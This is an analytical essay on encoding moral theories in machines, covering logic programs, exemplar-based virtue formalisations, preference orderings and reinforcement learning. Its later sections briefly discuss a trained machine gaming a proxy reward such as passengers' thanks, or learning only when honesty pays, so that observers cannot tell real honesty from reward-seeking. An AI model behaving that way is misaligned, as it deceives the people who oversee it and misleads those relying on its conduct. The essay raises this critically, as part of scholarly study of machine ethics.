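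Wright overstates the point about outward conduct in claiming that duties of right need no reference to the agent's intent. Wright's definition of murder includes malice, testimony has to be intentional, and the insanity defence depends on what the killer understood. Someone encoding legal duties can often leave out the agent's motives, but still has to represent mental states such as whether the agent acted on purpose.

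Leaving out motives removes much of Kant's ethics. The program has no maxims, so it can't apply the Formula of Universal Law. It treats a shopkeeper who is honest from duty the same as one who is honest only from prudence, which Wright would regard as correct for a court. It also leaves out duties that nobody may enforce, such as the duties to adopt other people's ends and to develop one's talents. Wright presents these omissions as a choice about what machines should do. The program encodes Kant's theory of justice more faithfully than most attempts encode his ethics, but it would be misleading to call it an encoding of his ethics as a whole.

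### A lunch date and a drowning child

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* mentions a simple conflict that the methods handle differently. I have promised to meet someone for lunch, and on the way I see a drowning child I could easily rescue. Everyone agrees that I should save the child.

Adding up scores gives that answer only when few people are waiting. Suppose that rescuing the child scores 10 and breaking my promise scores −1 for each person waiting. The total favors saving the child if one friend is waiting, but not if eleven are. Scores can represent some duties mattering more than others in a particular case, but they also let enough small duties outweigh a large one. Thresholds like MedEthEx's can prevent this if the training cases happen to put them in the right place.

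A fixed priority between duties makes the number of friends irrelevant, so it suits a theory with an absolute duty. Here it works badly whichever kind of duty comes first. If perfect duties such as keeping promises always come before imperfect ones such as helping, I have to go to lunch instead of helping. If helping always comes first, I may break any promise in order to do a stranger a trivial favour. The encoder can divide the duties more finely, into saving a life, keeping a promise and doing a small favour, but then the encoder makes most of the ethical judgements when choosing those divisions.

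If the duties are written with qualifications, the solver returns two answer sets, one in which the promise gives way and one in which the duty to rescue does. Somebody can then add an exception to the promise rule for saving a life. The exception makes the reason explicit, leaves the promise binding on other days and doesn't depend on how many people are waiting. But until somebody adds it, the program doesn't select either answer. No court would choose between them either, because a lunch promise isn't a contract. Without a score or a ranking, the choice falls to the person at the water, as Ross thought it should, or to the programmer if a machine is there instead.

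## Encoding virtue and character

Virtue ethicists also leave the decision whether to rescue a drowning child to the person at the scene, but they say much more about what her character should be. They ask whether she goes in because the child needs help or because somebody is filming, and whether she would have noticed the child if she had been looking at her phone. A rule such as "rescue a drowning child if you can" doesn't represent her motive or her attentiveness.

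### What a rule about acts leaves out

A virtue shows in a person's preferences and feelings as well as her actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an honest person also prefers honest friends and colleagues, brings up her children to be honest, and feels distress when people close to her cheat. So it is reckless to call somebody honest after seeing one honest act, or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing her reasons. A program that stores honesty as "tells the truth when asked" leaves out these preferences, feelings and reasons.

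Virtue also depends on feelings. Someone who returns a lost purse after fighting a greedy urge to keep it is, in Aristotle's term, merely continent. A fully virtuous person returns it without that struggle. Because both return the purse, a rule about returning lost purses can't distinguish between them.

Practical wisdom separates a good adult from a nice child. Both mean well, but the child doesn't yet understand what benefits people, and so may hide a painful truth from someone who badly needs to know it. The adult also recognises that sometimes only one feature of a situation matters.

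Many virtue ethicists explain right and wrong acts by way of such people. Linda Zagzebski defines a wrong act as one that a person with practical wisdom characteristically would not do, and would feel guilty about if he did. Michael Slote looks instead at the motives of whoever actually performs the act. The difference matters for the gangster who pays for his coffee. Zagzebski can say that he does the right thing for a bad reason, since a good person would pay too, but this is hard to say on Slote's definition. An encoder has to choose between them. Zagzebski's definition looks easy to write down:

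`wrong(A) :- act(A), -would_do(wise,A).`

All the difficulty is in deciding what makes `would_do` true.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a virtue ethicist must explain some other moral concepts in terms of virtue, though not necessarily all of them, and must not define virtue by a moral concept she takes to be more basic. An encoding is therefore unfaithful if it works out who or what is virtuous from a score for outcomes, much as Ganascia's Aristotelian program judges whether an act is just by its worst consequence. One way to check is to replace every virtue word in the program with a meaningless label. If the remaining rules are just a list of preferences, the program wasn't using character to explain anything.

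### McDowell's case against a code

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the best-known argument that no set of rules can capture what virtue requires. He starts with kindness, which seems to consist of attending to other people's feelings. But sometimes the important fact about an action is that somebody has a right to it, even though it will upset somebody else. A person who always spared people's feelings would act wrongly in such cases, so a truly kind person must also be sensitive to rights, and that sensitivity is part of fairness. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others. If he is right, a programmer can't finish and test a module for kindness before starting on fairness.

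McDowell also denies that a virtuous person decides by weighing reasons. When courage requires her to stand her ground, the danger is *silenced* as a reason to run away. She doesn't treat it as a reason that others outweigh, because in that situation it is no reason at all.

Logic programs can represent silencing better than scoring systems can. Suppose the person at the water is wearing an expensive coat:

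```
reason(stay_dry) :- expensive_coat, not silenced(stay_dry).
silenced(stay_dry) :- drowning(C).
```

While a child is drowning, the solver can't derive any reason for the agent to stay dry, however expensive her coat is. If the programmer instead used weak constraints with a penalty based on the coat's price, the agent would stay on the bank if the coat were expensive enough.

McDowell would object to the rule for `silenced`. The rule gives the wrong answer if a lifeguard is already swimming towards the child and a second rescuer would only get in the way. The programmer can add an exception for lifeguards, but then the lifeguard may be too tired to get there. McDowell thinks that "however subtle and thoughtful one was in drawing up the code", cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong.

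People resist this conclusion because they assume that a formula must lie behind any consistent series of judgements. McDowell attacks this assumption with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil seems to have understood the instruction "add 2", but after 1000 he writes 1004 and 1008, believing he is going on as before. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out. We are right to be confident that people won't do this, but according to McDowell our confidence rests on shared human responses, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, rather than on a rule that operates mechanically in the pupil's head. If even arithmetic depends on such responses, moral judgement is no worse for depending on them too.

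This removes one reason to expect a complete code of virtue, but it doesn't show that such a code is impossible. To argue that it is, McDowell relies mainly on the claim that the code should seem implausible to "an unprejudiced eye". The history of applied ethics gives him some support. As medical ethics grew in the 1960s and 1970s, more and more philosophers found that they agreed on general rules but still took opposite sides on the controversial issues. *Virtues and rules*, however, treats attacks on "mechanical" rule-based ethics as one of contemporary philosophy's best-known rhetorical tropes.

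The conclusion also depends on McDowell's demanding idea of virtue. If honesty only supplies a reason that other reasons can outweigh, its requirements are easier to write down. An encoding may also need to cover only a small part of life. MedEthEx's learned rule had to handle just 18 combinations of scores, and it might be possible to codify honesty for used-car sellers without codifying it for everyone.

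### Rules that name virtues

Critics thought virtue ethics couldn't guide action because it had no code of rules. They thought it could only tell people to find an admirable person and do what that person would do. That is little help to a student who wants to study music when her parents would prefer engineering, since she would have to work out which one Socrates would choose.

Rosalind Hursthouse replies that each virtue yields a rule, such as "do what is honest", and each vice yields a prohibition, such as "do not do what is dishonest". We have far more words for vices than for virtues, so these rules offer a lot of guidance. Someone who avoids being lazy, tactless, vindictive or short-sighted has ruled out many bad choices.

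Such rules are trivial to write in ASP:

```
:- do(A), dishonest(A).
:- do(A), unkind(A).
```

Rules such as "do what is honest" are a good answer to the critics, because a person who understands honesty can follow them. They help an encoder much less. McDowell and his allies attacked codes that even someone without virtue was supposed to be able to apply correctly. A computer needs a code of that kind, so somebody still has to state what makes an act dishonest.

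The rules can also conflict. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of her novel, which was dreadful. If the truth is unkind, praise is dishonest, and you have to give one or the other, the program has no answer set. Virtue ethicists often reply that such conflicts are only apparent. A wise person might see that it isn't unkind to tell a friend a truth she needs to hear before she gives up her job to write. The programmer would then delete the fact that makes the truthful answer unkind, and the solver would return that answer. But the programmer would have made the wise judgment, not the program, and might have to make a different one for another novelist.

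### Admiration, exemplars and traits

Zagzebski's theory seems to offer a way around these definitions. People can use the word "water" correctly by pointing at water, without knowing its chemistry. Similarly, she thinks, we identify good people by admiring them and then study them to learn what goodness involves. She calls these people exemplars, and holds that we have no criteria for goodness "in advance of identifying the exemplars of goodness".

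*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) translates part of this theory into logic, and *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) presents a revised version. Both use the logic in which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had earlier encoded the doctrine of double effect. It has operators for what agents believe, know and intend, and it represents how events bring about or end states of the world.

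A function μ assigns each state a utility at each time. The utility of an event e at time t is the total for the states it starts, minus the total for the states it ends, up to some horizon H:

`ν(e,t) = Σ from y=t+1 to H of ( Σ μ(f,y) for states f that e starts − Σ μ(f,y) for states f that e ends )`

Suppose Ana pulls a child out of a river and ruins her coat doing so. At each later time, the child's safety is worth 5 and the ruined coat is worth −1. If the horizon is two steps away, the utility of the rescue is (5 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 8.

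The other definitions build on this one. Here they are in simplified notation, with `B(a,t,…)` for what agent a believes at time t:

| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Admiration | `Admires(a,b,α,t) ↔ Pleased(a,t') ∧ B(a,t, a≠b ∧ t'<t ∧ Does(b,α,t') ∧ ν(b does α) > 0)` | a is pleased, and believes that somebody else has done something with positive utility |
| Exemplar | `Exemplar(e,l) ↔ ∃≥n t ∃α Admires(l,e,α,t)` | The learner l has admired e at least n times |
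| Trait | `Trait(⟨σ,α⟩,a)` | a does acts of type α in at least m situations, and σ is what those situations have in common |
| Learning a trait | `Learns(l,τ,t) ↔ ∃e (Exemplar(e,l) ∧ B(l,t,Trait(τ,e)))` | l believes that one of l's exemplars has the trait |
| Acting on it | `Learns(l,⟨σ,α⟩,t) → (σ → Does(l,α,t))` | l then does α whenever σ holds |
| Virtuous person | `Virtuous(s) ↔ ∃≥n a Exemplar(s,a)` | At least n agents regard s as an exemplar |
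| Virtue | `Virtue(τ) ↔ ∃≥n a (Virtuous(a) ∧ Trait(τ,a))` | At least n virtuous agents have the trait |

The table follows the 2019 paper's explanations where they differ from its formulas. The printed formula for an exemplar uses a symbol that normally means "exactly n", so Ana would stop being an exemplar if she performed one more admirable act. The printed formula for a virtue leaves out the word "virtuous", so lying would count as a virtue if n people were liars.

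The learner uses anti-unification to find what several situations have in common, replacing the parts that differ with a variable. For example, it generalizes "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill likes Jim" to "Jill likes X". If an exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the learner infers that one should be honest when talking with anyone.

### Utility comes before admiration

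Govindarajulu and colleagues took their account of admiration from a psychological model that defines the emotion as approving of someone else's praiseworthy action. In translating this definition, they replaced "praiseworthy" with "having positive utility", which changes the theory a great deal.

Suppose Ben also jumps into a river to save a child, but he doesn't reach her in time. The only effect of his act is a wet coat, so its utility is negative and nobody who knows this can admire him. Carl saves a child only because her parents have offered a reward. His rescue has positive utility, so any observer who is pleased about it admires him. The condition about being pleased can't make anyone admire Ben, because it can only withhold admiration from acts that already have positive utility.

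The 2018 version measures utility in a way that is even closer to utilitarianism, by adding up a state's utilities for all agents. But it also requires the act to have no harmful effects, so nobody can admire Ana, because she ruined her coat. The 2019 version drops this requirement, which allows people to admire Ana, but also a man who pushes somebody off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people.

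A programmer could get the right answer about Ben by assigning a high utility to having tried bravely to save someone. This is the consequentializer's method of counting the act as part of the outcome. It works only because the programmer already knows that bravery is good, and Zagzebski's theory was supposed to explain how we find that out.

The encoding therefore reverses her order of explanation. In her theory, we learn what is good from the people we admire, whereas in the encoding, μ determines what is good and the learner admires people who produce it. Govindarajulu and colleagues had raised similar objections to Thomas Hurka's definition of virtue as loving good states of affairs and hating bad ones. They said that his account needs a list of good and bad states to begin with, and that someone must still show how it differs from consequentialism. Both objections also apply to their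 own definition, though they acknowledge that the nature and source of the utility function remain open questions.

The simplest repair is to delete the utility condition and treat admiration as an input, supplied by people who say whom they admire. MedEthEx similarly takes ethicists' verdicts as data. This repair suits Zagzebski's theory well, because the theory starts from admiration. The encoder would also need to represent contempt, which matters as much as admiration in the theory but is not defined in the logic. It would also need a way to revise the list of exemplars as the learner compares them.

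### Traits and tea

Even with that repair, the definition of a trait would let one person have opposite traits. The 2018 version required a person to do the act in a large fraction of the situations where she had alternatives. The 2019 version counts only the situations in which she does it. If m is 3, a seller who has told the truth three times and lied 97 times has the trait of truthfulness. She also has the trait of lying in the same kind of situation, so anyone who learns both traits from her has to tell the truth and lie at once.

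The learner also takes on every trait that it believes an exemplar has, whether or not the trait has anything to do with the acts it admired. If Ana drinks tea every morning, somebody who admires her rescues will learn to drink tea every morning too. If enough virtuous people drink tea every morning, the definitions count the habit as a virtue, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses tea-drinking as an example of a habit that doesn't go deep enough to be one. The preprint of *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) quotes the philosopher Mark Alfano's list of nine core conditions of virtue ethics. One of them is that, other things being equal, it is better to have a virtue than not, and the definitions don't guarantee that this is true of tea-drinking.

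An encoder could exclude tea by letting the learner copy only traits that the admired acts display. Including the exemplar's reasons is harder. A trait here pairs a situation with an act, so it is closer to a habit than to a virtue. The logic's operators could record why Ana acted, which is a real advantage over a plain answer set program, but the learner would have to infer her reasons from her actions.

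### The honest seller

Govindarajulu and colleagues illustrate the 2019 version with a marketplace where a seller can describe an item correctly or lie about it. Agent A has a new item and an old one. A describes both correctly, and agent D watches and believes that A knew the condition of each. D also regards A as an exemplar. D then learns this trait:

- **Situation:** D believes that x is the case and that saying so has positive utility.
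- **Act:** D says that x is the case.

D has another item, which D believes is old. When somebody asks about its condition, D says that it is old. The prover derived this in 3.6 seconds.

The example doesn't test the definition of admiration, because the programmers entered the fact that A is D's exemplar. The printed input also contains no utilities, so D has no basis for believing that the answer has positive utility, and the trait as printed wouldn't lead D to give that answer. Either the prover was given information that isn't printed or it used a simpler trait.

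The utility condition also doesn't belong in a definition of honesty. Suppose the buyer would be equally happy with an old clock, but D would lose the sale by admitting its age. If the total utility of admitting it is negative, the trait no longer requires D to tell the truth. Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, writes that an honest agent "does not calculate when honesty pays". D calculates every time, though if the utilities cover everyone, D is weighing everyone's benefit and not only D's own.

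In the 2018 version of the example, items are either broken or unbroken, and the learned trait is to state whatever is the case, with no utility condition. Taken literally, this makes the seller far too honest, because it applies even when nobody has asked. A householder with this trait would tell an approaching murderer where his friend was hiding without being asked, which Kant never demanded.

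Adding a condition that somebody has asked would keep the householder from speaking unprompted. Whether he should then tell the murderer the truth depends on how the programmer described the earlier conversations. Anti-unification keeps whatever the examples share, so if the descriptions of Jack and Jill both include being harmless, the learned trait covers only harmless listeners, which excludes the murderer. But if both descriptions include brown eyes, the trait also excludes people with blue eyes. It takes practical wisdom to see which of these facts matters, and here the programmer, not the learner, exercises it when deciding what to record.

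McDowell expected this problem. Children learn to be kind from a few examples and some talk about why those were the things to do, and can then handle new cases. He thinks it is a mistake to suppose that they must have guessed from so little evidence a universal formula of the kind anti-unification produces.

### The ant's preferences

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) defines virtues directly as preferences. He wants agents that behave as an ethical person would, and explicitly sets aside anything that depends on mental states or motives. The designer chooses the virtues and their priority.

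His definitions use the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five levels of human need, which run from food and shelter at level 1 to fulfilling one's potential at level 5. An agent is selfish if it prefers its own needs to another's more basic ones, altruistic if it prefers another's more basic needs to its own, and sacrificial if it gives up its own more basic needs for another's less basic ones. Selfishness is wrong, altruism is right, and sacrifice goes beyond what ethics requires.

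Bench-Capon applies these definitions to Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each insect can work or play. Play meets a level 5 need, but whoever plays will have no food in winter. His account condemns play unless the two have made an arrangement. The grasshopper is irresponsible if it ignores the winter and imprudent if it risks starving. It is selfish if it expects the ant to feed it, because the ant would have to give up a communal feast, which meets a level 3 need.

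In winter, the ant must decide whether to feed the grasshopper or keep the surplus for the feast. This time the preferences don't settle the matter:

| The ant's choice | Preference between needs | If they had agreed on a summer off | If the grasshopper just played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Own feast over another's life | Promise-breaking | Justice |
| Give food | Another's life over own feast | Promise-keeping | Tolerance or mercy |

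By definition, an ant that refuses is selfish in both cases. Yet Bench-Capon says that nobody can criticise an ant that refuses in order to punish the grasshopper, because its behaviour is "hard but fair". The needs are the same in both cases and only the history differs. So either the ant is allowed to be selfish, or justice is more than a preference between levels of need. Bench-Capon leaves the choice between justice and a limited tolerance to the society or the individual agent.

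This fits McDowell's argument well. He allows that several concerns may bear on a choice, and asks why a virtuous person acts on one rather than another. He denies that a ranking of concerns explains this, because he thinks no one can lay one down in advance for every situation. In his view, the virtuous person sees one fact as the important one. Bench-Capon's ranking picks out the grasshopper's hunger, and he then has to bring in the idle summer from outside the ranking.

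The agent chooses an act by building arguments for and against each option, based on the values that option would promote or demote, and evaluating those arguments using its order of preference among the values. Bench-Capon says this makes the method "somewhat like consequentialism". Character here is a label on a preference ordering, since the agent would make the same choices if a programmer deleted the words "selfish" and "altruistic".

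The labels can still be useful. Bench-Capon imagines a chess program that accepts a safe draw when its team needs a win. Someone who inspects its preferences can see that it put its own record before the team's and call that selfish. Such a preference might be hard to find inside a complicated utility function. The agent can also take in arguments that its designer didn't foresee. If the grasshopper says it has a gun, the ant can add its own life to the considerations and hand over the food. A preference order that stays the same across choices is also at least a stable disposition, which a rule about a single act doesn't provide.

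### Training a disposition

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue that programmers shouldn't try to write virtues down. Because Aristotle held that practical wisdom concerns particular situations and comes from experience, they conclude that a machine can acquire it only by learning, and they propose reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent tries out acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy (its way of choosing acts) to collect more reward.

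Berberich and Diepold are particularly good on moral attention. On a crowded bus, noticing that an elderly woman needs your seat is harder than deciding to give it to her. None of the programs for the murderer's question has to pick out what matters, because a person has already selected the facts it starts with. Berberich and Diepold suggest that a machine could learn to recognise such situations from other people's thanks or by watching exemplars. Learning this way is much closer than any ranking of needs to what McDowell's virtuous person does, which is to see what matters.

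Berberich and Diepold want the reward to measure *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for living well, and they admit that specifying such a reward is a major challenge. It may be even harder because most virtue ethicists think that living well consists at least partly in acting virtuously, rather than being a separate result of virtue. To reward it correctly, the designer would already need to know how to recognise virtuous acts. If the designer rewards something easier to measure, such as thanks from passengers, the machine learns to do whatever earns thanks.

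One proposed solution is to learn the reward from exemplars. In inverse reinforcement learning, software observes how someone behaves and estimates the reward function that best explains that behaviour. A second stage then trains the machine on the estimated rewards. The software therefore represents an exemplar's character as a numerical ranking, which to that extent is another preference ordering, though nobody has to write it by hand. The trained machine needn't use the ranking when it acts. It may give up its seat from something like habit, in which case a disposition explains the act, even though the machine acquired that disposition by being trained to maximise reward.

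With enough variety in the data, this method might even separate people with different motives. The data might show, for example, that the gangster stops paying for his coffee when the security camera is broken. But Berberich and Diepold suggest recording volunteers in test situations, and expect them to behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded. This helps teach a machine to pay for coffee, but it is a very poor way to find out who is honest, because being recorded makes people behave better, just as the security camera does.

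Berberich and Diepold also argue that a temperate machine would never want limitless self-improvement and would not want to lose its temperance, because that virtue would be part of its character. This may be true, but it doesn't help anyone check whether training has produced a temperate machine.

Naser makes a related proposal, in which virtues act as priors, or starting assumptions, that steer learning towards stable traits. An agent would then tell the truth by default instead of working out each time whether to do so. The trait's stability depends on the strength of the prior. If lying keeps earning rewards, the evidence can eventually overcome a prior in favour of honesty. The designer can prevent this by assigning lying zero probability, but that turns the virtue into an absolute ban.

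A learned disposition may also be impossible to interpret. Berberich and Diepold concede that it is hard to give reasons for actions in virtue ethics, and harder still when a machine's virtues consist of the weights of a neural network. This is a serious problem for a virtue ethicist, because an observer who can't find the machine's reasons can't tell whether it is honest or has only learned when honesty earns a reward.

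Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written constitution rather than logic. The version it announced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.
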